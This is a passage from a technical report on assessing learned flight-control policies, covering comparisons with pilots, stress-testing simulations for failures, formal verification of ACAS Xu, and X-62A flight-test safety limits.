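The computer works through every pair in order, then divides the final value by the number of matched pairs to get the distance between the flights. This distance is zero in the bank-angle example. But a second's delay could be fatal against a missile, so the assessor should also report how much stretching the match required.

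The assessor must choose which quantities to compare. Cilan and colleagues describe a manoeuvre by its roll angle, flight-path angle, heading and Mach number. They leave out position because the same manoeuvre traces a different path at another height or in another aircraft, and they measure heading relative to the start. An assessor can combine such quantities by dividing each by its standard deviation among the pilots:

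$$c(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_m \left(\frac{x_{m,i}-y_{m,j}}{s_m}\right)^2}$$

Here x and y are the values of quantity m in the two flights, and s is the pilots' standard deviation. Differences between angles are measured the shorter way around the circle, because banks of 179 degrees left and 179 degrees right are 2 degrees apart, not 358. *TACO* (2025) describes a similar problem in a drone policy, which commanded opposite rotations for heading errors of +180 and −180 degrees even though these are the same attitude.

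A different approach ignores the order of events and asks whether the policy visits the same states as pilots do. Put all the states from the policy's flights in one pool and all those from the pilots' flights in another. The energy distance between the pools is

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

where X and X′ are random states from the policy's pool, and Y and Y′ are random states from the pilots'. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. This is a good way to detect a policy that spends far more time inverted or at low speed than pilots do. It can't detect familiar states in an unfamiliar order, such as rolling upright before levelling the flight path instead of after.

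Another option is to train a classifier to tell the policy's flights from the pilots'. If it does no better than guessing on flights it has not seen, the difference is either small or something that classifier cannot learn. *Aircraft Trajectory Dataset Augmentation in Latent Space* (2025) used this method to compare real and computer-generated aircraft tracks, and gave the same task to four air traffic controllers.

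### Comparing the policy with a model of pilots

A model trained to imitate pilots can estimate how likely a pilot would be to take each of the policy's actions. The usual training method is behaviour cloning, which Gorton and colleagues write as

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{s \in D} L\big(\pi(s), \pi^*(s)\big)$$

D is the set of states in the pilots' recorded flights, π* is what the pilots did in those states, and L measures the error in the model's prediction. *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (2022) describes such a model, trained on a pilot's straight-and-level flying in the X-Plane simulator and used as a reference for giving students feedback.

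To compare a policy with pilots, the model has to give probabilities and not just its best guess. The measure is then the average log-likelihood of the policy's actions:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \hat{p}(a_k \mid s_k)$$

A low value means that, according to the model, a pilot would rarely act like that. It can reveal an odd action in an ordinary situation, which a comparison of visited states would miss. As with surrogate models, the assessor should also ask for the value during the manoeuvre itself.

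Gorton and colleagues warn that cloned models, like other learned policies, are weak in states that were rare in training. The models' probabilities therefore mean very little once the policy being assessed reaches a state that no pilot visited. A poorly chosen model can also go wrong in familiar states. If half the pilots break left and half break right, a model that predicts their average will predict straight flight, which none of them flew. The best check is to leave some pilots out of the training data and see what probability the model assigns to their flying.

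Manoeuvre classification gives a result that is easier to discuss with a crew. A classifier assigns each part of the flight to a named manoeuvre, such as a loop or a barrel roll, with a probability for each name. It needs an extra class for manoeuvres that match none of the names:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_c\, p_c & \text{if } \max_c\, p_c \ge \tau \\ \text{unrecognised} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

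Neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so it is safer to also require a minimum similarity to known examples. The assessor then compares how often the classifier fails to recognise the policy's flying with how often it fails to recognise the pilots'.

For comparing a policy's flying with pilots' flying, *Maneuver Identification Challenge* (Samuel, Gadepally and colleagues, 2021) provides thousands of trajectories from pilots practising in simulators, along with example manoeuvres by experienced pilots. People have labelled some of the trajectories good or bad, but "bad" means physically implausible, not badly flown.

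A manoeuvre with a familiar name may not suit the situation. A classifier might correctly label part of the X-62A's left turn as a bunt, but the assessor would not know from the label that this was an odd way to turn left.

### A worked example with 20 pilots

In this example, which uses invented numbers, twenty pilots each evade the same simulated missile once, from slightly different speeds and heights. The policy evades it 200 times, with starting speeds and heights drawn in the same way. The assessor scores each flight by its median time-warped distance from the pilots' flights, without comparing any flight with itself. The pilots' scores range from 0.8 to 2.1, and the assessor wants to set a threshold at their 95th percentile.

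With only 20 scores, the best place for it is the largest, 2.1, which a new pilot would exceed about one time in 21. If the policy flew exactly like the pilots, the expected number of its runs above the threshold would be

$$\frac{200}{21} \approx 9.5$$

So about 10 flagged runs would be no evidence that the policy flies differently. Some spreadsheet functions place the 95th percentile of 20 values close to the second largest, which would raise the expected number of flagged runs to about 19.

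The actual number could easily be higher or lower, because the threshold depends on one pilot's flight. A policy that flew exactly like the pilots would have a one in 11 chance of no runs exceeding the threshold and about a one in 20 chance of 29 or more exceeding it. The probability of 46 or more is below 1%, so a result of 46 would be hard to explain by chance.

Using more measures increases the false alarms. With eight independent measures, each with its own threshold, the expected number of runs that exceed at least one is

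$$200\left(1-\left(\frac{20}{21}\right)^{8}\right) \approx 65$$

Real measures overlap, so the true figure would probably be between 10 and 65. The standard remedy is to divide the 5% among the eight measures, but a threshold of 0.6% for each would require at least 159 pilots. A more practical method is to calculate each measure's distance from the pilots' average in standard deviations, take the largest of the eight as the flight's score, and set one threshold for that score. The expected number then returns to about 10.

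If five pilots had flown four times each, the 20 scores would contain much less information than scores from 20 different pilots, and one unusual pilot could set the threshold alone. The policy's runs may not be independent either. If all 46 runs above the threshold contain the same push, the assessor has only one finding to explain.

### Review by pilots

Pilots can notice things that no formula covers, but knowing that a computer flew the aircraft may change their judgement. Pilot reviewers should therefore watch recordings of the policy's flights and human pilots' flights without knowing which is which. The clips should have the same length, display and data rate, and should not include cockpit voices. Reviewers should see them in random order, with a few repeated to check whether each reviewer judges the same clip consistently. Pilots who flew in the baseline should not review, because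 they may recognise their own flights.

It is also useful to ask reviewers separately whether they would have expected the manoeuvre, whether it looked unsafe and whether it helped, because a single score for "good flying" would combine these judgements.

Raw agreement between reviewers can be misleading. Suppose two of them each call 10 of 100 clips unfamiliar and give the same answer on 88. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

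$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these reviewers agree much less than 88% suggests.

*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020) gives a useful example of such a review, although none of the opponents were flown by humans. Dutch F-16 pilots fought simulated groups of four aircraft. Professionals had written half of the groups' behaviour by hand, and a form of reinforcement learning that selects from a library of rules had produced the other half. Five weapons instructors then watched recordings without knowing which was which and rated nine statements from 1 to 5.

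Toubman had planned for each instructor to rate 33 recordings in three hours, but he cut the number to ten after a trial with two other instructors showed that the plan was unrealistic. The recordings showed cockpit displays, and the instructors left the statement about whether the opponents flew realistically blank more often than any other. Some said they could not judge it. A review of manoeuvres therefore needs a display that lets pilots see how the aircraft are flying.

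Toubman measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between the items rated with the disagreement between raters. For the average of all five instructors' ratings, it was 0.65, which is usually considered moderate. Calculated from the same statistics, the value for a single instructor is only about 0.27, so one pilot's opinion of a manoeuvre is weak evidence.

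Toubman also tested whether the ratings were equivalent, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Ratings counted as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within a set margin, which ranged from 0.6 to 1 point. Six of the nine statements passed. On two others, the instructors rated the machine-generated opponents higher, including for how often they came within threatening range (3.9 against 3.2). The ninth was inconclusive. Margins of up to a point are generous on a five-point scale, so "equivalent" ratings could still differ noticeably.

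One instructor, unaware that he was describing the machine-generated opponents, said that some manoeuvres were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no direct tactical advantage. The average ratings would not have shown this.

### Whether experts can tell the difference

Navarro and colleagues asked their 26 pilots to rate the second aircraft and say whether a human was flying it. Their planner searches possible future manoeuvres using a model trained on recorded flights, so it is not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

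| Who flew the second aircraft | Pilots who thought it was human |
|---|---|
| Human pilot | 12 of 26 |
| Planner | 18 of 26 |
| Simpler algorithm | 12 of 26 |

The pilots chose "human" no more often for the human pilot's flying than for the simpler algorithm's. They chose it most often for the planner's, but if they had been guessing, 18 or more would have done so about 4% of the time. Navarro and colleagues suggest that the pilots took predictable flying as a sign of a human. The experiment is a poor test of whether the planner flew like a person, because the pilots couldn't recognise a person's flying.

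The planner strayed significantly further from the reference path than the human did, but pilots' ratings of the two for performance and safety did not differ significantly. A policy can therefore pass a review by pilots and still fly measurably differently from a human.

*Learning Probabilistic Trajectory Models of Aircraft in Terminal Airspace from Position Data* (2018) used a harder test. Two professional pilots each saw 25 pairs of tracks near New York's JFK airport and had to pick the real one in each pair. They were right 54% of the time, and the paper concludes that the generated tracks are visually indistinguishable from real ones. But with only 50 judgements, the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 68%. The pilots also saw only plots of the path and height, which would hide jittery control inputs and most effects on the crew.

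People on board may notice more. In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022), passengers said after each stretch of road whether they thought a human or an AI was driving, or that they were not sure. The AI driver passed as human with some passengers in some trials but failed the test overall. The accounts of the X-62A and Gripen E flights describe no comparable blind test, so the evidence that agents fly those aircraft differently comes from people who knew whether an AI was flying.

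### Why distance from pilots does not measure danger

Navarro and colleagues also ran simulations without human pilots, in which aircraft flown by copies of the same algorithm had to land together. With two aircraft, 30% of those under the simpler algorithm failed because they came too close to the other, compared with 2% of those under the planner. But among the aircraft that landed successfully, those under the planner strayed about a quarter further from the reference paths, which came from recorded flights that followed the rules. Navarro and colleagues think the planner left the standard path to avoid other aircraft. Ranking the two algorithms by their distance from pilots' usual paths would therefore have favoured the one whose aircraft more often came too close to each other.

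A manoeuvre may also be unusual because pilots know that it kills people. In the worked example, the assessor should first explain the 46 runs above the threshold, but the other 154 could still include a flight below the minimum height, so the assessor should check all 200 against the aircraft's stated limits.

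## Searching simulations for dangerous manoeuvres

Checking every run against the aircraft's limits catches only the failures that happen in those runs. If a policy does something unsafe once in 10,000 flights, 200 simulated flights will probably all look safe. The assessor can simulate many more flights, or steer the search towards conditions in which the policy is likely to fail. If either method finds no failures, the assessor has to decide how strongly that suggests the policy is safe.

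### What a set of clean runs is worth

Suppose the policy breaks a limit with probability p on each run. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this calculation, known as the rule of three, to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 operations. By the same rule, a policy that completes 100 test points without a failure could still fail on up to 3% of similar flights.

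A team would need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years, to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Littlewood similarly finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that anyone can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability. Running 10,000 copies of a simulator at 100 times real speed would produce three billion hours in about four months, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated aircraft, and any flaw in the simulator would be present in every hour.

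The rule also requires independent runs, two possible outcomes and a constant probability of failure, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*. Tests of a learned policy often break these conditions. If 1,000 runs are small variations on ten missile engagements, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent runs, for which the exact bound is 26%. The probability of failure also changes whenever engineers retrain the policy, so strictly speaking the count of clean runs would restart at zero with each of Centaur's weekly versions.

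The runs must also represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Tail chases suited the interceptor drone, so an absence of failures in them would not be evidence that it could safely approach from an angle. The simulator has to record every kind of failure, including collisions.

### Writing a rule for danger and not for novelty

A directed search needs a definition of failure that a computer can score. In civil aviation, a convenient one is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these is an actual collision.

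Suppose the rule is that the aircraft must always avoid a near mid-air collision and always stay above 1,000 feet. Let d_h and d_v be the horizontal and vertical distances to the other aircraft and h the height, all in feet. The robustness score of a flight is then

$$\rho = \min_t\,\min\left\{\max\left(\frac{d_h-500}{500},\ \frac{d_v-100}{100}\right),\ \frac{h-1000}{1000}\right\}$$

The score uses the larger of the first two terms because either kind of separation is enough. It then uses the smaller of that result and the height term because the aircraft needs both separation and height. The minimum over time gives the value at the worst moment of the flight. A negative score means that the flight broke the rule.

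For example, two aircraft at 3,000 feet that are 400 feet apart horizontally and 250 feet apart vertically score 1.5. If the vertical gap shrinks to 90 feet, the score falls to −0.1. Dividing by the limits puts all three terms on a similar scale. Otherwise, a search could concentrate on whichever quantity has the smallest numbers.

This rule doesn't depend on bank angle, stick movements or how a pilot would have flown. The X-62A's left turn by pushing would pass as long as the aircraft kept its height and separation. A rule that limited bank to 60 degrees would flag many harmless manoeuvres and miss a gentle descent into the ground. The assessor can add a limit on negative g if the aircraft or its crew has one, but the fact that pilots seldom push is not a reason to add it.

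The height term has a weakness. If the simulation stops as soon as the missile misses, an aircraft at 2,000 feet passes even if it is diving too steeply to recover. A better rule replaces h with the lowest height the aircraft would reach if it pulled out at once:

$$h_{\text{low}} = h - \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right)$$

Here V is the speed, γ the dive angle, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load factor in the pull-out. The formula assumes constant speed and wings already level. At 800 feet per second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull-out takes about 1,400 feet, so the aircraft at 2,000 feet would bottom out at about 600 feet. This flight passes the original rule but fails the better one.

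### Falsification

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides the search for failures into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the likeliest one, and estimating how often failures occur. Falsification is the first of these. It turns the search into an optimisation problem:

1. The assessor writes the safety rule and its robustness score.
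2. They decide what the search may vary, such as the starting speed, the wind, sensor errors and the opponent's manoeuvres, and set a range for each.
3. The simulator flies the policy under one set of conditions and returns the score.
4. An optimisation algorithm proposes new conditions that it expects to score lower.
5. The search stops when the score goes negative or the computing budget runs out.

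The score lets the search use safe flights to decide what to try next. If moving the opponent's start 10 degrees to the left lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.9, it makes sense to try moving it further. With only pass or fail, both flights would get the same result.

The main risk is that the search gets stuck at a point where every small change raises the score, although a failure exists elsewhere. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) shows how often a search can miss a failure. It compares ways of calculating robustness on four simulated vehicles, including an F-16. The researchers deliberately chose rules that 55% to 90% of their searches would break, so the other 10% to 45% found no violation even though one existed.

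Repeating the search from different starting points makes it less likely that a failure is missed. If each search has an independent 55% chance of finding the failure, five searches will all miss it only about 2% of the time. The assessor won't know the real success rate, but can estimate it by planting a known fault in a copy of the policy and counting how many searches find it.

Other work applies similar rules to learned flight controllers during flight. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) trains an F-16 controller by reinforcement learning in the AeroBench simulator, then adds a protective shield and a monitor that checks written rules inside the control loop. A team that has written rules for such a monitor could reuse them for falsification.

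### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification can find failures that hardly matter, because an opponent free to do anything can almost always cause a collision by swerving at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a second learner as an adversary to search for the most likely failure.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots when to climb or descend. The method starts from a probability model of the disturbances, such as wind, sensor errors and the manoeuvres of other aircraft. At each time step, the adversary chooses a disturbance x in state s, the system under test responds, and the adversary receives the reward

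$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

R_E is a fixed bonus for causing a failure, and d is the miss distance, which guides the adversary towards near misses before it has found a collision. The third line penalises unlikely disturbances. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among failures, the most likely sequence scores highest. A collision that needs three independent one-in-ten events scores higher than one that needs a single one-in-10,000 event.

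Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not read its internal state, so their adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determined the disturbances. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the encounter exactly. The approach would also suit a policy whose network the supplier does not reveal, although the replays should run on the same type of processor.

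The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft and 100 between three. All the encounters began from positions likely to lead to trouble.

| Search | Simulated flights per encounter | Encounters with a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 2,000 | 18 of 100 |
| Three aircraft | 1,000 | 25 of 100 |

In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random sampling with the same computing time found none. Because the adversary was designed to cause collisions, the 18% is not a failure rate, and an assessor can't use the clean runs from a directed search in the rule of three. The other 82 encounters can't be counted as safe either, since the search may have missed a failure.

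In several two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction, so a pilot told to climb did so from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft failures, the systems exchanged conflicting messages and instructed all three pilots to fly at the same vertical rate, so the aircraft gained no separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. The adversary found it independently, which is good evidence that the method finds real weaknesses.

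Which failures rank as most likely depends on the disturbance model. Lee and colleagues think that sudden swerves towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts, because it left out the early warnings that pilots receive. Their model came from radar records of real traffic, but an assessor of a combat policy is unlikely to have comparable data on how an enemy would fly, so the ranking will partly depend on guesses about the opponent.

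A variant called differential stress testing runs two systems side by side and looks for failures in one but not the other. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39. A team that retrains its policy every week could use this method to check each new version for failures that the previous one didn't have.

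Researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

### Importance sampling

To estimate how often a policy fails, the assessor needs to know how likely the conditions behind each failure are. Importance sampling draws the conditions x from a distribution q that produces many failures, then weights each failure by how much more or less often it would occur under the real distribution p:

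$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

Suppose gust strength follows a normal distribution and a policy fails whenever a gust is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. That happens about 3.2 times in 100,000 flights. If the assessor instead draws gusts from a distribution centred on that threshold, about half the runs fail, and the assessor gives each failure a small weight to correct for the oversampling. With 1,000 runs, the estimated failure rate will typically be within about 7% of the true value. Plain random sampling would need around seven million runs for the same precision.

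The method can give badly wrong estimates if q makes some of the failures too rare. Suppose the policy also fails when the gust is more than 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, which happens about 23 times in 100,000. A distribution centred on +4 will practically never produce such a gust. The assessor will still estimate a failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000, with an apparently small error, when the true rate is eight times that. If one such gust did occur in 1,000 runs, its weight would be so large that the estimated probability of failure would exceed three million.

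Drawing a tenth of the runs from the real distribution keeps every weight at or below 10. The assessor could still miss the second group of failures, which would take about 4,300 of those runs to find on average. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* recommends the cross-entropy method for choosing q systematically. This method adjusts q over several rounds, but it can concentrate on one group of failures and undersample another.

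If the search biases a random disturbance at every step, the weights for the steps multiply, which makes them unstable over long flights. If the average squared weight is 1.1 for a single step, it grows to about 117 over 50 steps and exceeds 10²⁰ over 500, the number of decisions in a ten-second flight at 50 decisions a second. Biasing a few quantities that are fixed for the whole flight, such as the starting position or the average wind, is usually safer.

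*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) instead builds up an estimate of where the failures lie. The search finds individual failures along the way and can then pick out the most likely, so it serves all three tasks.

### Covering the operating conditions

A search can find failures only within the conditions it is allowed to vary. Lee and colleagues found failures involving fast turns in two-aircraft encounters but not in three-aircraft ones. They attribute the difference to how they generated the three-aircraft encounters. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that fast turns are harmless when three aircraft meet.

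The assessor should therefore list the conditions that matter, divide each into bands, and record the number of runs and the lowest score for every combination of bands. Seven conditions with five bands each give 78,125 combinations. If that is too many, a few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of bands from different conditions. These runs would expose a failure that occurs whenever two bands coincide, such as low speed with a strong tailwind, but could easily miss one that needs three conditions together or occurs in only part of a band.

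Simulation runs spread evenly across conditions include rare ones that random traffic would almost never produce, but their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in normal operations. Runs sampled from realistic traffic are better suited to estimating that rate, so it is best to keep the two sets separate and report both.

### What formal verification proved about ACAS Xu

The aim of formal verification is to prove that no failure exists within a stated set of conditions. Its standard test case is ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X that advises uncrewed aircraft on turns. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its lookup table, which reduced the memory needed from more than 2 gigabytes to under 3 megabytes.

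Each network has 300 internal nodes that pass on a positive input (on) and output zero otherwise (off). For any given combination of on and off nodes, the network reduces to linear equations that are easy to check, but 300 nodes have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The algorithm in *Reluplex* (2017) avoids trying most of them. It temporarily allows a node's output to be wrong for its input, tries to correct the mismatch, and considers the on and off cases separately only if repeated corrections fail.

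The researchers used it to check ten rules, including these:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two rules) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst option | Proved for 1 network, broken by 35 |
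| With a large vertical separation, never advise a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, advise only "clear of conflict" or another weak left | Broken by the one network tested |

The 35 networks that broke a rule did so because they tend to repeat their previous advice, which is harmless. The last result in the table was a real discrepancy that simulations had also revealed, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. They caution that their software used rounded arithmetic, so it could not strictly guarantee its proofs.

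### What closed-loop analysis adds

Each of these rules applies to a single piece of advice, but a network could give sensible advice in every situation and still cause a collision over a whole encounter. Ruling that out requires a closed-loop analysis, which also covers how the aircraft moves and the advice the network gives next.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near mid-air collisions. At each step they calculated which states one second earlier could have led there, and ran the networks to check in which of those states the system would have given the advice that led there. If they could trace a collision back to a state where the aircraft were still beyond the system's range, they had found a complete route to it. They rounded the state to a grid before giving it to the networks, to keep the number of cases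 finite, then replayed each suspected failure without rounding.

They usually found a real failure within a minute. In one failure, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

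Bak and Tran assumed that sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed the advice instantly and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Collisions under these favourable conditions are strong evidence of a flaw in the networks, although the networks were compressed versions of an early prototype. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft using it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. That proof depends on the same assumptions and doesn't cover the original, unrounded system.

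Random simulation would have made the system look safer. When the aircraft started at different heights and were converging vertically, batches of 1.5 million random runs averaged 0.07 failures each, so most batches had none. By the rule of three, a batch with no failures limits the failure rate to two in a million under that sampling, at 95% confidence. That bound would have been correct even though the system still contained routes to collision. With both aircraft at the same height, 150 million random runs produced no failure in which the own aircraft flew faster than about 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at about 882.

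### Why these proofs don't yet extend to a fighter policy

Network size is one obstacle. The general problem of checking such a network is NP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the possible node states make the search grow exponentially. Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but those had only 300 nodes. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, and still cites ACAS Xu as a sign of its potential for real-world networks.

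Bak and Tran's method only has to run the network, so it works for networks of any size. However, it becomes harder to use as the number of inputs grows. ACAS Xu's networks each have five inputs, whereas a policy with 20 inputs and ten grid values for each would have 10²⁰ input combinations.

Long flights are the other obstacle. Many closed-loop methods slightly overestimate the set of possible states to be certain of including every real one. If the set becomes 2% too wide at each step, it will be about 20,000 times too wide after 500 steps and will probably include a collision even if none is possible. Bak and Tran's calculation avoids this growth, but it relies on simple turns at constant speed. Their 159-second failure contains about 159 decisions, the number a policy running at 50 decisions a second makes in just over three seconds.

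A narrower proof may therefore be more practical, such as one showing that the policy never commands a descent in a small range of low-altitude states. Another option is to verify a simple monitor that can override the policy, and use simulation to find out how often the monitor would have to intervene.

### From a list of failures to a flight-test plan

A directed search tends to return the same failure many times. The 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't came from only ten starting encounters, so the number of failures is a poor measure of the number of problems. Lee and colleagues grouped their two-aircraft failures by hand into categories such as crossing in height during the pilot's delay, fast turns and sudden aggressive manoeuvres. Most failures had several contributing factors.

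For a learned policy, the assessor can align the last ten seconds or so before each failure by dynamic time warping and group the flights that look alike. The next step is to change one factor at a time in a typical member of each group. If the failure disappears when the sensor delay is removed but not when the wind is, the delay belongs in the description of the group. The assessor can then look for the cause:

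| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Consequence for the flight-test plan |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | A pilot's manoeuvre from the same state avoids the failure, and a second simulator agrees | Keep these conditions out of the plan until the team has dealt with the problem |
| The simulator | Correcting a suspected flaw removes the failure | Add a safe test that measures the doubtful quantity, such as control delay |
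| The situation | No manoeuvre that anyone tries avoids the failure | Check whether the aircraft could get into this state, and plan to stay away from it |
| The rule | Engineers and pilots agree that the flight was harmless | Rewrite the rule and score the earlier runs again |

The plan should include test points based on each remaining group, but not the failure itself. The assessor can move the conditions away from the failure until the predicted score is comfortably positive, then order several points by decreasing margin. Before the flight, the team should write down the predicted score for each point and how far the measured score may fall below it before testing stops. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters, limited to those in which the aircraft could stay safely apart. They used the results partly to check and update their simulations,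 according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

If the team changes the policy, it should replay every saved failure and then run a new search. The replays show whether those failures are fixed, but the search is still needed because the new policy may fail in conditions that were safe for the old one.

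## Flight testing a learned policy

Some simulator errors show up only in flight. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told Fortune (2024) that until an agent flies, "it's all guesswork". The first flights have to take place before anyone knows how the policy will handle the real aircraft, so the crew's safety can't depend on the policy flying well. The X-62A protects its crew with safeguards that are much older than the agents.

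### The X-62A's protections

Lockheed and Calspan, a research company, developed the VISTA NF-16D in the 1990s to imitate how other aircraft fly. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) describes a second flight-control system that runs in parallel with the normal F-16 one and that the crew engages only in the air. The front-seat pilot flies through this experimental system. The back-seat safety pilot can take over at any time, so teams can try new control software without extensive verification first.

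Agents now fly through a similar arrangement. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight-controls engineer for the X-62A, calls it a "sandbox for autonomy". The agent sends commands as if it were flying a simulated model of the aircraft. When Singletary and colleagues connected their protective software to the jet, an intermediate module gave the software the aircraft's state and converted its load-factor commands into pitch-rate commands. Software connected this way can command 5 g but can't move the elevator directly.

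The aircraft also has safety trips that monitor over 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental system, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the 2022 upgrade for AI left them unchanged. A Calspan brochure (2005) describes the automatic monitor that backs up the safety pilot as quadruple-redundant, so a single fault should not disable it.

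Gray told The Air Current that after a limit is tripped, things still look bad for a moment and then slowly improve, so each limit has to leave room for the recovery. He also said that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. But normal F-16 flying includes practice dogfights, and James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, calls dogfighting "inherently very dangerous" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, citing dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s.

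The experimental system has a narrower flight envelope than the F-16 itself. *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001) gives its load-factor limits as +6.8 and −2.44 g. If these limits still applied in 2025, the agent that pushed to turn left can't have gone much below −2.4 g without a trip, and it could not have pulled 9 g.

### Setting limits that don't depend on style

A trip has to act early enough to protect the crew, but not so early that it ends the manoeuvre the team wanted to see. The best way to do both is to base the limit on whether the aircraft can still recover from its present state, however it got there.

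Take a minimum height of 10,000 feet, which is the figure that Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives for the company's agents on the X-62A. The height at which a trip has to act is

$$h_{\text{trip}} = h_{\text{floor}} + V t_d \sin\gamma + \Delta h$$

where V is the speed, γ the dive angle, t_d the time needed to level the wings and build up g, and Δh the height lost in the pull-out, from the earlier formula. At 800 feet per second, with a 5 g pull-out and a delay of one second:

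| Dive angle | Height lost during the delay | Height lost in the pull-out | Trip acts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 139 ft | 75 ft | about 10,200 ft |
| 45° | 566 ft | 1,405 ft | about 12,000 ft |

A fixed trip at 12,000 feet would be safe in both dives but would end the shallow one about 1,800 feet too early, while one at 10,200 feet would let the aircraft descend below the floor in the steep dive. A trip based on a calculated recovery height avoids both problems, and it works the same way whether the aircraft pushes into a dive or rolls and pulls into the same dive. The delay should be longer for an inverted aircraft, which first has to roll upright.

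Singletary and colleagues' system works on a similar principle but doesn't end the run. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest margin h to any limit along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

λ is close to 0 when there is plenty of margin, leaving the pilot in full control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over. The constant β sets how early the blending begins.

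In September 2024 flight tests, the system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while a human pilot tried to break the limits. It intervened further above the floor than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the limit. The measured load factor also exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the system's model. The team could prevent this by setting the command limits slightly inside the real ones.

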